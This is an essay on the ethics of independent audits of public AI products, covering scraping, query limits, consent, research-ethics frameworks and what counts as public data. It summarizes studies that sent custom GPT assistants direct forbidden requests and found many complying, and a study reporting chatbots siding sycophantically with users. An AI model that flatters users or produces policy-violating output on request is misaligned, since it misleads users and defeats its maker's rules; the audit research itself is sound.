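# The Ethics of Auditing Publicly Available AI Products from Outside

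## What an outside audit of an AI product is, and the research rules it inherits

An outside audit of an AI product is a test of a deployed service by people who do not work for its maker and have no special access to it. Researchers audit chatbots, custom assistants and AI search tools, often to learn whether they give false, biased or dangerous answers. The ethics of the practice concerns what auditors may read, how many questions they may send, whether the company's rules bind them, and what they may publish.

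*Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) reports a typical outside audit. It tested medical assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store, a public catalogue of custom versions of ChatGPT, without needing OpenAI's help. Over three days in January 2026, the researchers ran 171 medical search terms through the store and copied what it shows about each result. After they removed irrelevant entries, 6,233 medical assistants remained. Questioning all of them would have strained OpenAI's query limits, so the researchers chose 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom. They gave each assistant one clinical scenario five times, because the same assistant can answer differently on each try. Between 25 and 30 percent scored below 0.8 on G-Eval, a method in which another language model grades the answer for accuracy.

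### The product, the model and the ways in

The team tested AI products. An AI product is the whole service people use, which combines a language model (the trained system that turns one text into another) with hidden instructions, filters, tools and an interface. Two assistants in the GPT Store can run on the same model and still give different advice because their makers wrote different instructions or switched on different tools.

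Software developers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Everyone else uses the chat interface on a web page or in an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes and often got different results. Companies generally do not disclose which exact version of a model answers in the chat window, so the study could only compare each chat product with its nearest documented equivalent. To use the chat interface, the team opened eleven paid test accounts, which are accounts researchers create to query a product.

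The store listings are public metadata, which is descriptive data about a product that a service shows or sends to any visitor, such as the product's name, description, maker, rating and usage count. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025), an earlier study of custom assistants, searched the GPT Store for the 10,000 most common English words and gathered metadata on 651,022 assistants. Gated content, by contrast, is behind a barrier meant to select who may see it, such as a private setting, human approval or a technical block.

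Collection on that scale means scraping, which *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) defines as automated collection of data designed for use or display on a web page or app. A scraper may read the page itself or query the undocumented API that feeds it, which the company built for its own site and never offered to outsiders. Official APIs are open to outside developers on the company's conditions. An audit can need more than one of these methods. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of Reddit's AI search tool, researchers collected users' posts through Reddit's official API. Reddit has no research API for the AI answers, so the researchers entered their questions on the public search page and recorded the answers.

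Website owners state their wishes about automated visitors in two places. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically) should leave alone. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for these files, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that the rules are not a form of access authorization. This leaves open how much weight a researcher should give them. Terms of service are the contract a company sets for using its product. Users accept some of these contracts by clicking a button and others, according to the company, just by using the site. Most social media companies forbid automated collection without permission, as Brown and colleagues note. People disagree about whether a researcher who breaks such a term does something wrong or only takes a legal risk.

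A rate limit is a cap on requests per unit of time. The GPT Store's cap is tight enough that researchers who had collected 651,022 listings estimated that questioning every listed assistant would take four to six years. Auditors also limit their own requests. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries in any three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a service's own limit. They say they did this both to respect the providers' limits and to set off fewer bot detectors, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint was courtesy and how much was self-protection.

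### Five kinds of audit

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial bias in housing. Later researchers sent employers résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, "Emily" on one and "Lakisha" on another, and compared the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed applying the method to internet platforms and described five designs for such audits.

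| Design | What the researchers do | Does it need other people's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtain the algorithm and study it | Not to read the code, though its behavior may depend on user data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Survey users, or ask them to share their queries and results | Yes, with the users' agreement |
| Scraping audit | Send repeated requests to the platform and record the results | No, unless the results contain people's posts or profiles |
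| Sock puppet audit | Write programs that pose as users | No, the researchers invent the users |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pay or recruit people to carry out set tasks on the platform | No, if the testers follow a script or play a role |

A code audit depends on the maker's disclosure unless the code is already public, so it is seldom an outside audit. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would settle much. Reddit had published part of its ranking algorithm, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did.

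Asking users what they saw burdens the platform less but the users more. People misremember what a website showed them, which is a reason to collect saved pages or screenshots instead. When users knowingly hand over copies of their own records, researchers now call this data donation. Researchers don't assign these users to conditions at random, so if one group gets worse results, the cause remains uncertain. The people whose experience matters most in an audit of health or financial services may also be the least willing to share it.

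Sock puppets solve that problem because a researcher can invent a user who is poor or has HIV without exposing a real person. However, they require deception and put false data into a live system. Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing because a person who runs an assigned search need not deceive anyone and is unlikely to break rules against bots, though the testers must be paid.

AI audits rarely fit neatly into one design. The medical study began as a scraping audit of the store and then added scripted questions. Wang and colleagues used test accounts but gave them no invented life story and switched off chat history and memory, so their work falls somewhere between a scraping audit and a sock puppet audit.

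*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits, also lists the "carrier puppet", a false user whose actions change the system and may affect real users. This may happen on a small scale in the GPT Store, which displays a conversation count for each assistant. Of the 6,233 medical assistants, 1,662 had fewer than ten conversations. If the store counts each test question as a conversation, five questions would make an assistant that almost nobody uses look noticeably more popular.

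### Belmont and Menlo

The early discrimination audits openly broke ordinary research rules. Landlords and employers did not know they were in a study, and they spent time on applicants who did not exist. Even those who did not discriminate lost just as much time. Sandvig and colleagues use the Belmont Report to explain why this was tolerated. A US national commission issued the report, a statement of principles, in 1979, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes it as *Read the Belmont Report*.

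The commission named three principles and tied each to a practice. Respect for persons means treating individuals as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are not, so researchers seek informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms, so researchers systematically weigh risks and benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commission called for fair selection of subjects in response to cases like the Tuskegee study, which left poor rural black men without effective treatment for syphilis.

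These principles allow limited exceptions to consent. The commission allowed researchers to withhold information from subjects only if the study cannot work otherwise, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief people where appropriate. A discrimination audit easily meets the first condition, because a landlord who knows about the audit will not discriminate. But Sandvig and colleagues observe that many published audits do not mention debriefing. The research question must also be important enough to justify the imposition on subjects. In 2001 a Columbia business professor studied customer service by mailing New York restaurants a false complaint of food poisoning. His dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

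Audits have long been criticized for wasting people's time and testing them without their consent, but much of that objection doesn't apply when the audit tests software such as a chatbot. The audit can still affect people indirectly, and the Belmont principles are hard to apply to those people because the principles deal with research subjects. Partly for this reason, according to the section *Four principles* in *Bit by Bit*, the US Department of Homeland Security convened a group in 2010, after ethical failures by computer security researchers, and the group produced the Menlo Report.

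*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally et al., 2012) keeps the three Belmont principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. This principle obliges researchers to find out which laws, contracts and private agreements apply to their work, to be open about their methods and results, and to take responsibility for their actions. It does not require obedience in every case, but when laws conflict with one another or with the public interest, researchers should have an ethical justification ready for what they do and accept the consequences.

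For product audits, the larger change is in whose interests researchers consider. Dittrich and colleagues extend respect for persons to individuals who "are not targets of research yet are impacted", and they want researchers to ask whether a project has "human-harming potential", not only whether it has human subjects. Their list of stakeholders includes the users of the system under study, the company that owns it, and malicious actors. Malicious actors' interest in a published flaw is a reason to describe it carefully.

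### Why an ethics board may never see the project

The legal duty to seek review is narrower than either set of principles. In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or support, and university ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs), apply it. Under HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), the part of the rule that sets its scope, a living individual is a human subject if a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction with that person and uses or studies it, or if the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information about them. Private information includes behavior in a setting where a person can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded, and information that someone gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public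 view, such as a medical record.

Suppose an American team repeated the medical audit. Ogundoyin and colleagues, who did the original, work at Australian universities under different rules. The American team could conclude that it has no human subjects, because neither half of the definition applies. The assistant is not a living individual, so sending it questions is not interaction with a subject. Its listing may identify a maker, who is a living individual, but the maker posted it for strangers to read, so on the ordinary reading it is not private.

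*What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a study of app-store reviews of AI products, makes the same argument that the work needs no board approval because the reviews are public and stripped of identities and the researchers did not intervene. This is a plausible reading of the Common Rule, but the paper also quotes reviewers' own words. Dittrich and colleagues warn that public data may still contain fields that identify people, and they advise researchers to take the question to their board. They also report that many computing researchers never do, because they either have not heard of the requirement or believe they are not studying people.

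Testing a product can affect the people who build it and the people whose writing it draws on. The medical audit's dataset keeps the ID of each assistant's creator, and the same paper classes about half of the assistants it assessed as breaking OpenAI's usage policies. A reader might trace that verdict back to an account, and one account had published 690 assistants. Reddit's AI answers draw on posts that people wrote for other members of a forum. Contextual integrity is the view that information should flow by the norms of the setting where people shared it. Under this view, researchers may not be free to use those posts however they like just because anyone can read them.

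### Three limits that auditors set themselves

When no board reviews an audit, the auditors have to set their own limits. Ogundoyin and colleagues read only public metadata, limited their queries, and avoided users' conversations and gated content. The same three limits recur across recent audits, though the wording varies.

Using only public metadata guards against intrusion. A maker who sets an assistant to private has chosen who can use it, and an auditor who gets around the setting overrides that choice and may also break the law. So the researchers who studied Reddit's AI search did not try to bypass authentication, access controls or other technical protections.

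A cap on queries protects the company and other users, because heavy automated traffic costs the company money, can slow the product, and can distort usage figures that other people rely on. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared ChatGPT's consumer interface with its API, using staggered browser sessions and varied delays between requests. The researchers judged the effort proportionate for a service with more than a billion users. That reasoning is sound for ChatGPT, but not for a small developer's product, where the same number of requests could be a burden.

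The rule against using private user data is meant to prevent exposure. People tell a medical assistant about symptoms, drugs and fears to get advice, and they have not agreed to let a stranger read the exchange. If the researcher can identify the person, such conversations are close to the Common Rule's example of private information. An auditor who does not use them protects those users and keeps the project outside the definition that would require review by an ethics board.

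## The argument for testing a product without its maker's permission

Restraint makes an audit less harmful, but it does not explain why researchers may test a product when its maker has not agreed. The usual justification rests on five premises:

1. People affected by a product have a strong interest in knowing how it behaves.
2. The maker's own reports, and the testers it invites, do not reliably supply that knowledge.
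3. Outside tests can supply some of it.
4. Auditors can keep the harm small.
5. The maker's wish to avoid examination does not outweigh the public's interest.

Together these points support testing without permission, but only if researchers design the audit to keep the harm small.

### The interest in knowing

Columbia University argues for testing social media platforms without the companies' permission because hundreds of millions of Americans depend on the platforms for news and for contact with one another, and even the companies do not fully understand the influence they have. Similar reasoning applies to AI products. Chatbot users see only the answers they receive, so someone who gets bad advice cannot tell whether people who write in another language, or describe the same problem differently, get better advice.

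Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, give an example from Google Search. Nobody could learn from their own searches how Google's results vary by language and place. Researchers who compared results across countries found that Google showed suicide helplines far more often in some languages and places than in others, and in some countries apparently not at all.

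The public's interest in how a product behaves is weaker when the product has few users or the stakes are low. Because the interest is limited to the product's behavior, it gives the public no claim to the company's source code or business plans.

### What a company's own figures leave out

When companies release a model, they publish its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Testers often run benchmarks through the API, but buyers and journalists take the scores to describe the chatbot. Wang and colleagues, at Stanford, tested that assumption on two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini.

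The researchers used nine benchmarks. Six measure general abilities such as school mathematics, science and common sense, and for these they used a shortened set of 858 questions instead of the original 28,659. The other three test for social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever is asking. Between March and May 2026, they sent each question to the API and the chat window within seconds of each other, did this five times, and scored both sets of answers with the same software.

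The API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than the chat answers (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the chat window, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The chat products were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.9 percent through the API.

The average includes some large differences. The sycophancy test uses pairs of posts about a personal conflict. The second post is rewritten so that its writer is in the wrong, and a system fails if it takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27 percent of pairs through the API and 56 percent in the chat window. The chat product did better on a few tests. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, scored about 2.5 points higher on the bias questions in the chat window than through the API. Rankings also differed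 between the two. On a test of working out what a sentence refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but lost to it by 0.7 in the chat window.

Wang and colleagues say that switching from the API to the chat window can degrade performance as much as downgrading a full model version. That comparison is looser than it sounds, because it averages the size of the differences between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 regardless of direction. When gains are counted against losses, the newer version, with its reasoning switched off, scored 1.3 points lower than the older one.

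The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing the API's settings. Adding publicly circulating versions of each chatbot's hidden instructions brought the consistency of the answers close to the chat product's but barely changed the accuracy gap. Changing how much randomness the model uses made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing how much it reasons before answering made a significant difference in only one of eight comparisons.

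One possible explanation is that a company runs a different version of the model in the chat window. It may also route requests to different versions, or enroll some accounts in experiments, without telling anyone. The team compared three accounts per provider on the bias test and found no significant differences, but that check would miss a rule that applies to all chat traffic. Each provider's accounts were on a single subscription tier, and the ChatGPT accounts were Enterprise, so the free version may behave differently.

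The paper also contradicts itself about its procedure. According to the main text, every question was asked in a new chat, but according to an appendix, the bias questions were asked one after another with the earlier conversation still in context. A rerun with new chats gave nearly the same scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.3 Instant, so the earlier conversation probably did not affect those two models' scores on that test.

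Whichever of these explanations is right, readers cannot safely treat an API score as a measurement of the chatbot. If the gap comes from a different model version, the published score describes a version the chatbot's users do not get. The study is a reason to test the chat product, but it does not show that outsiders must do the testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run the same comparison more easily, since they know which model answers. The case for outside testing depends on whether the companies would publish an unflattering result.

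Companies give some researchers official access. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from social media, where official data access has a longer history. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026), an article on randomly sampling YouTube and TikTok videos, reports that these arrangements commonly require researchers to get a study's details approved and to show the company material from it before they publish. It also cites a check of TikTok's research API in which more than 55 percent of a supposedly random sample of videos dated from Saturdays.

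*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that API terms typically require researchers to delete any content the company has removed, so their data will understate how much harmful content users encountered. Access can also depend on luck. When Urman and colleagues helped many students apply for Twitter's academic API, Twitter approved some applications and rejected virtually identical ones without giving reasons.

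Better official access would fix some of these faults, but researchers would still have a reason to collect data without permission. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) points out that TikTok's research terms forbid scraping, yet nobody can tell whether the official data is complete without an independent sample. This is a good reason for enough outside testing to check what the company supplies, which may be much less than researchers would like to do.

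### What outsiders found in the GPT Store

OpenAI reviews custom GPTs, the assistants in its store, before listing them publicly. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested how many break OpenAI's policies anyway. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" and ended up with 782 romantic, cybersecurity and academic assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each assistant's name and description, wrote five direct requests for something the policies forbid, and judged the answers. An assistant failed if any of its answers violated the policies.

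By that standard, 58.7 percent of the assistants failed, including 98.0 percent of romantic assistants, about two-thirds of academic ones and 7.4 percent of cybersecurity ones. The overall figure depends heavily on how many of each kind the search found, so it can't serve as an estimate for the whole store. It also counts assistants that give a forbidden answer when someone asks for one, and their ordinary users may see very different answers.

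The researchers checked the judge, GPT-4o, against human labels. Three people first labeled the same 30 answers independently. They agreed well on direct requests (0.826 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all on requests disguised as fiction or role-play (0.126), so the researchers left disguised requests out of the main test. One person then labeled 40 answers to direct requests, and GPT-4o matched 39 of the labels. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed violations, was 0.975.

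Forty answers labeled by one person are weak support for verdicts on 782 assistants, and failing an assistant for a single violation magnifies any mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 40, and its errors were independent, about 12 percent of fully compliant assistants would fail at least one of their five questions. Errors at that rate could not produce the 98 percent failure rate among romantic assistants, but they could account for the entire 7.4 percent rate among cybersecurity assistants.

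A published verdict can damage someone who did nothing wrong. This can happen when a test misjudges an answer, or when it interprets a policy differently from the company that wrote it. OpenAI's ban on GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship" is a single sentence, which the researchers expanded into a test that also rules out romantic role-play and sustained affectionate language. OpenAI might interpret its ban differently.

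An assistant's builder may not be to blame for how it responds. When Rodriguez and colleagues put the same questions to plain GPT-4, they got the same verdict in 93 percent of the 688 cases they could rerun. One popular assistant, advertised for searching and summarizing documents, wrote a complete university essay on request. The researchers attribute this to the underlying model's general willingness to do academic work.

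Auditors can reduce the risk of false accusations by publishing their criteria, and by having a person check each case and telling the company before they name anyone. Rodriguez and colleagues sent OpenAI their evidence. OpenAI replied five days later, expressing interest and directing them to a public form for reporting assistants one at a time, which was unworkable for the number they had found. Over the next two weeks, seven of the assistants disappeared from the store. OpenAI may have disagreed with most of the verdicts or never reviewed them.

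### Property and security

Companies tend to regard their platforms as private property on private servers. In a 2021 talk defending a "right to audit", Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, recalled a company that compared scraping to digging a hole in the middle of a shop for science. According to Urman and colleagues, whose paper responds to the talk, Sandvig replied that a large platform would seldom notice an audit, whereas a landlord in a traditional discrimination audit loses working time.

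An audit may do no damage, but an owner's right to keep people out does not depend on damage. A shop, for example, may turn away a visitor who would break nothing. The better reply to this objection is that the company has already invited the public to use the product. An auditor who asks a public chatbot questions is doing what everyone is invited to do, though in greater numbers and for a different purpose. Owning the servers gives the company a strong claim to limit the load on them, but a much weaker claim to decide what people may learn from using the product. This reply fails for a private assistant, because its maker never invited the public to use it.

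It can also be hard to tell what a company wants. A representative of one large platform told researchers that the company did not mind academic scraping and kept the ban on scraping in its terms to stop commercial rivals. A researcher who co-wrote the power-asymmetry paper asked another platform for permission and got it, then asked for confirmation to show a journal. The platform agreed to that too, until its legal department advised against putting anything in writing. Always requiring permission would block research that some companies are happy to see.

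A company also loses when an audit finds a real fault. That loss cannot count against the audit, or the companies with the worst products would have the strongest case for being left alone. The burdens that do count are the ones auditors can control, such as server load and disruption. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) describes an audit in which consenting users shared the ads Facebook had shown them. The researchers caused no extra ad views and made no additional requests to Facebook except for details of how advertisers had targeted the ads. In the GPT Store study, the main test needed fewer than 4,000 messages.

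Security is a more serious ground for refusal, since a company cannot easily tell a researcher's script from a data thief's. Tech Policy Press's *Enabling Independent Research Without Unleashing Ethics Disasters* notes that many people cite the Cambridge Analytica scandal as companies' main reason, or excuse, for restricting access. The political consultancy acquired data on millions of Facebook users from a researcher with a quiz app. The harm came from personal data, which an audit doesn't need to collect if it sends a chatbot invented questions.

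The auditors' software is a risk because spammers could use it just as well. Rodriguez and colleagues share the program that operates the store only with researchers whose position and aims they have verified. Wang and colleagues released theirs, with guidance on limiting requests and obeying the law. Withholding the software is safer, but it makes the results harder to check and makes the auditors gatekeepers themselves.

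### Auditors who answer to no one

Outside auditors appoint themselves. *Ethical and legal dilemmas of digital accountability research* (2024) observes that researchers who investigate companies and governments often work without institutional guidelines or accountability mechanisms. In the experience of Urman and colleagues, university lawyers typically say no to such research, ethics boards say it is outside their responsibility, and researchers often go ahead without formal approval.

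One reply is that other researchers can check the work. Zuckerman (2021), in *Demand five precepts to aid social-media watchdogs*, wanted the code for studies that use donated data to be open to public review for security flaws. Open code helps less with chatbots because the product keeps changing, and Wang and colleagues concede that audits of chat interfaces are brittle and hard to reproduce. Formal supervision would help, but it could add to the risk-averse academic practices that Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker (2026), in *6 principles for independent research in a digital world*, already count among the obstacles to independent research.

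Urman and colleagues go further and question whether auditors act in the public interest at all. Sandvig considered the right to audit uncontroversial partly because he thought they did. His critics answer that research mainly benefits researchers, who earn salaries and promotions from it and may want to keep good data from rivals. Sandvig's account also left out users, whom audits can harm. If researchers post offensive material in a self-help forum to test how the platform moderates it, vulnerable people will read it. A private chat with a bot has no other readers, so most AI audits avoid this harm, but an audit of a bot that replies in a public forum might not.

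Power also varies among researchers. Tenured professors can often rely on their university's lawyers, while a junior researcher facing a corporate complaint may lose the next contract, and with it the right to stay in the country. Urman and colleagues think this helps explain why audits concentrate on Western platforms and English-language content. If so, audits may be least likely to reach the people who most need them.

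The case for testing without permission still holds despite these criticisms, because it depends on the public having an interest in the results, and a finding can be true and useful even if the researcher hoped to advance their career. The criticisms do undermine any claim that researchers may decide for users what risks users should bear. Urman and colleagues favor involving users in the design of audits, partly because users can spot harms that researchers would miss.

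### The company's consent and the person's

Arguments about permission often fail to distinguish the company's consent to a study from the consent of the people whose data the study uses. *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers* points out that debates about collecting data without permission rarely consider the people who created the content. In *Research ethics and platform Terms of Use*, a contributor to an internet researchers' mailing list argues that terms exist to protect the company, so obeying them does not guarantee that users are safe, and breaking them does not necessarily hurt anyone.

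A company can consent when its users have not, and users can consent when the company has not. Facebook allowed the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal onto its platform, but most of the people whose data the app gathered had not consented. In the Facebook ad audit, users took part willingly, but the company's terms prohibited automated collection. When researchers send invented questions to a chatbot and collect no one's data, only the company's consent is in dispute.

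Ethan Zuckerman and Ryan McGrady of the University of Massachusetts Amherst defend "unpermissioned research", which is done without the company's consent. *From WEIRD to Wide* (Zuckerman, 2025) uses the term for building datasets without the cooperation of the platforms under study. Zuckerman and McGrady's team generates billions of random YouTube video addresses and records which ones exist. This reaches videos that search and recommendations seldom show, and the median video in their sample had 42 views.

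Zuckerman and McGrady (2026) are much more careful about the consent of the people in the videos than about YouTube's. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* compares YouTube to a Budapest archive of faulty snapshots, some of which researchers rescued from a photo laboratory's bins. Nobody in the pictures had agreed to become part of a historical record, so the archive blurs the faces in the few it puts online. Many people who upload videos to YouTube are also addressing family and friends, even though anyone can watch.

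The fullest statement of their conditions is in the article they wrote with Zheng and colleagues. It defends unpermissioned methods as often the only way to get data that is in the public interest, and as essential even where companies offer adequate access. In return the team accepts these limits:

- Its public websites show only totals and distributions, such as how many videos have fewer than 100 views.
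- The public dataset leaves out every field that could identify a video or its uploader, including titles and descriptions.
- Only researchers who apply can get the full sample. They must promise not to pass it on, reveal personal information or try to connect videos with people's identities.
- Software uses a YouTube video's audio to detect the language, after which the team discards the audio. It archives neither sound nor pictures.

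These privacy conditions all protect uploaders, not the company. The article's ethics section sets no limit on requests, and the team updates its software to comply with, or work around, YouTube's new technical requirements. The team that studied Reddit's AI search was stricter on this point and bypassed no technical protections. Most chatbot audits would easily meet the privacy conditions because they collect little information about anyone.

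## What counts as public

Auditors who promise to read only public material have to decide what is public, and people use the word in at least four senses:

1. Technically reachable: someone with the right address or software can get it.
2. Shown to anyone: the service displays it to every visitor.
3. Meant for anyone: the person who posted it wanted strangers to see it.
4. Fair to use for any purpose: nobody has good grounds to object, whatever the reader does with it.

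Something can be reachable without being on general display, and it can be on general display without being meant for everyone. Character.AI, a platform where people create chatbot characters for others to talk to, lets a creator mark a bot "unlisted". Anyone with the link can open the bot, but it does not appear in the site's search. The legal scholar Daphne Keller, in Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of "Publicly Accessible"* (2025), mentions parents who post a video of a baby's first steps on YouTube for distant relatives. YouTube shows the video to anyone, but the parents meant it for a few people.

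Material meant for anyone to see may still not be fair to use for every purpose. Xiao recounts in *Bad Bots* how Clearview AI scraped more than three billion images from sites such as Facebook and Twitter to build a facial recognition program. The company argued that users had made the images public and no longer had a privacy interest in them. Many of those users were probably happy for strangers to see their photographs, but that does not mean they agreed to a system that can identify them anywhere.

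Arguments about public data often show that data is public in one of these senses and then treat it as public in another. *The Public Information Fallacy* (Hartzog, 2019) describes Danish researchers who in 2016 released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including answers about drug use and sexual preferences, without hiding the users' identities. When critics objected, one researcher replied that the data was already public. The scraper had been able to reach the profiles, but the critics were asking whether it was fair to publish them as a dataset.

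Hartzog argues that neither law nor policy has a settled definition of "public". Some people call information public because anyone can get it, because many people already know it, or because society has an interest in it. Others mean that some authority has designated it as public, or only that it is not private, which moves the dispute to the word "private". He concludes that the label is a value judgment and that people should argue about the values directly. This goes slightly too far for audits, since whether a page opens without a password is a fact. Auditors can rely on that fact to explain how they got the page, but they need a further argument for what they do with it.

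### Contextual integrity

One way to make that argument is through contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Nissenbaum (2019) begins *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* by denying that privacy means secrecy, since people have to share information about themselves to get medical care, find work or keep friends.

An analyst therefore begins by identifying the setting, as Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* advises, and then describes the flow by five features:

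- the subject, who is the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the condition under which the sender passes it on, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle

Consent is the most familiar condition, but there are many others, such as confidentiality, a sale or a judge's warrant. The analyst has to specify all five features before comparing the flow with the norms of the setting, because changing just one or two may violate those norms. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* describes patients who would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company. The subject, the sender and the type of information stay the same, while the recipient and the condition change.

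Nissenbaum disputes the claim that "public is public". Shoppers can see into one another's carts, but a company that records your cart on ten different days learns things that ten people who each glance at it on one of those days do not. People on a street can usually see who is looking at them, but they cannot see who is watching through a video camera, even if it films only what a passerby could see.

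A flow of information that breaks the norms is presumed wrong, but it can still be justified. Nissenbaum weighs the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and free speech, and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality protects patients from embarrassment, but it also serves the purpose of health care, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same purpose can sometimes justify disclosure, for example to public health officials trying to contain a disease. There could be a strong case for an audit that used personal information to expose a dangerous medical chatbot, provided the audit needed that information.

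Nissenbaum's theory is harder to apply to new products because it favors established norms by default. She acknowledges the criticism that such norms may merely suit the powerful. Character.AI dates only from 2021, so its users have had little time to develop norms about who may study their bots. Nissenbaum allows an analyst to skip the comparison with older practice and consider interests, values and purposes directly, but this leaves much more to the analyst's judgment.

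The five features also omit what the recipient does with the information. Two researchers may receive the same thousand forum posts on the same terms, but one counts them while the other quotes one under its author's name. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a sixth feature, use. Research ethics needs it too, because many of an auditor's choices concern what to keep, quote and share.

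### Zimmer's reply to "the data is already public"

In September 2008, researchers from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles released data from the Facebook profiles of an entire class of students at an unnamed American university. Facebook and the university had given permission, and Harvard's ethics board had approved the project, but nobody had asked the students.

When critics raised privacy concerns, the project's leader, Jason Kaufman, answered that his team had used nothing "not otherwise available on Facebook". He asked whether someone who sat in a public square and took notes on people's behavior would need their consent. Zimmer (2010) attacks both parts of this defense in *But the data is already public*.

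Facebook let students show their profiles only to members of their own university's network. The team's research assistants apparently belonged to that network, so they could open profiles that were closed to outsiders. Of the 1,640 students in the class, 1,446 had profiles the assistants could view. The team's own documentation warned that a profile was "public" or "private" only from the perspective of the assistant who downloaded it. Zimmer does not know how many students had restricted their profiles, but he thinks it likely that some had. Nissenbaum's five features show what changed for those students:

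| Feature | On Facebook | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A student | The same student |
| Sender | The student | The research team |
| Recipient | People at the same university | Researchers whose applications the team accepted |
| Type of information | Profile details such as politics, tastes and friendships | Many of the same details, combined with university housing records |
| Condition | The student's privacy setting | Approval by Facebook and the university, and a signed user agreement |

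Zimmer also rejects the comparison with a public square. An observer in a square sees whoever happens to pass, cannot watch everyone at once, and learns little beyond what people look like. Kaufman's team, by contrast, started with a list of students' names and e-mail addresses, covered the whole class, and planned to collect the profiles every year for four years. It recorded students' home states, political views and sexual interests.

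The team had removed names, delayed the release of data on students' cultural tastes, and made other researchers promise not to identify anyone. But within days Zimmer worked out that the university was Harvard, without opening the dataset. The free documentation and the team's public remarks narrowed the field to seven colleges, and only Harvard offered the exact majors listed. The documentation also showed that the class had only one student from each of five states, including Montana and Wyoming. Anyone who could identify the student from Wyoming might find that person's political views in the data. The team soon suspended access to the dataset, and it was still offline a year later.

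Zimmer did not try to identify any student, and he reports no case of one being harmed. He argues that people can be wronged without being harmed, because taking their information out of its intended setting and gathering it in a database offends their dignity. This is the most debatable part of his case, since it would count against a great deal of research on public posts, including studies that publish only totals. His point about access is harder to dispute, because it requires only that a privacy setting someone chose should carry some weight.

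Neither the company's permission nor an ethics board's approval prevented the problem. Brown and colleagues report that boards usually treat publicly available online content as exempt or as not human subjects research, and that practice appears to vary widely between universities. They also cite a survey in which few Twitter users knew that researchers used public tweets, and warn that children are even less likely to understand this.

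For audits of AI products, Zimmer's arguments apply once the auditors start to collect what creators and users have written.

### What each barrier protects

The central issue in the Harvard case was a barrier that the research assistants could pass without noticing. Auditors of AI products face six common kinds of barrier, listed here roughly from most open to most closed.

| Barrier | What a visitor needs | What it usually protects |
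|---|---|---|
| Open page | Nothing | Nothing |
| Free sign-up | An account that the service grants automatically | A business interest, such as keeping track of users |
| Paid plan | Money | A business interest |
| Unlisted link | The exact address | A person's wish for a small audience, though weakly |
| Human approval | Someone's decision to let them in | The people inside |
| Technical block | A way around a measure that stops them | Servers, commercial data or people, depending on the block |

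The ethical weight of a barrier does not depend on how hard it is to pass. Free sign-up and paid plans are not ethically relevant gates, because they admit anyone who registers or pays. A paid plan may cost hundreds of dollars a year, but an auditor who buys one intrudes on nobody. Human approval is a gate. An unlisted link is a borderline case, because it is free to open but the person who made it may have wanted to keep strangers from finding it. People who create a link to share a chatbot conversation may have the same wish.

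Technical blocks are the hardest to judge because an outsider often cannot tell why the company put them there. A block may stop a flood of requests that slows the product for everyone, keep out a commercial rival, or protect users' messages. An auditor should not bypass a block that protects messages. The ethical objection is weaker if the block only keeps out competitors, but the auditor would be guessing that this is its purpose.

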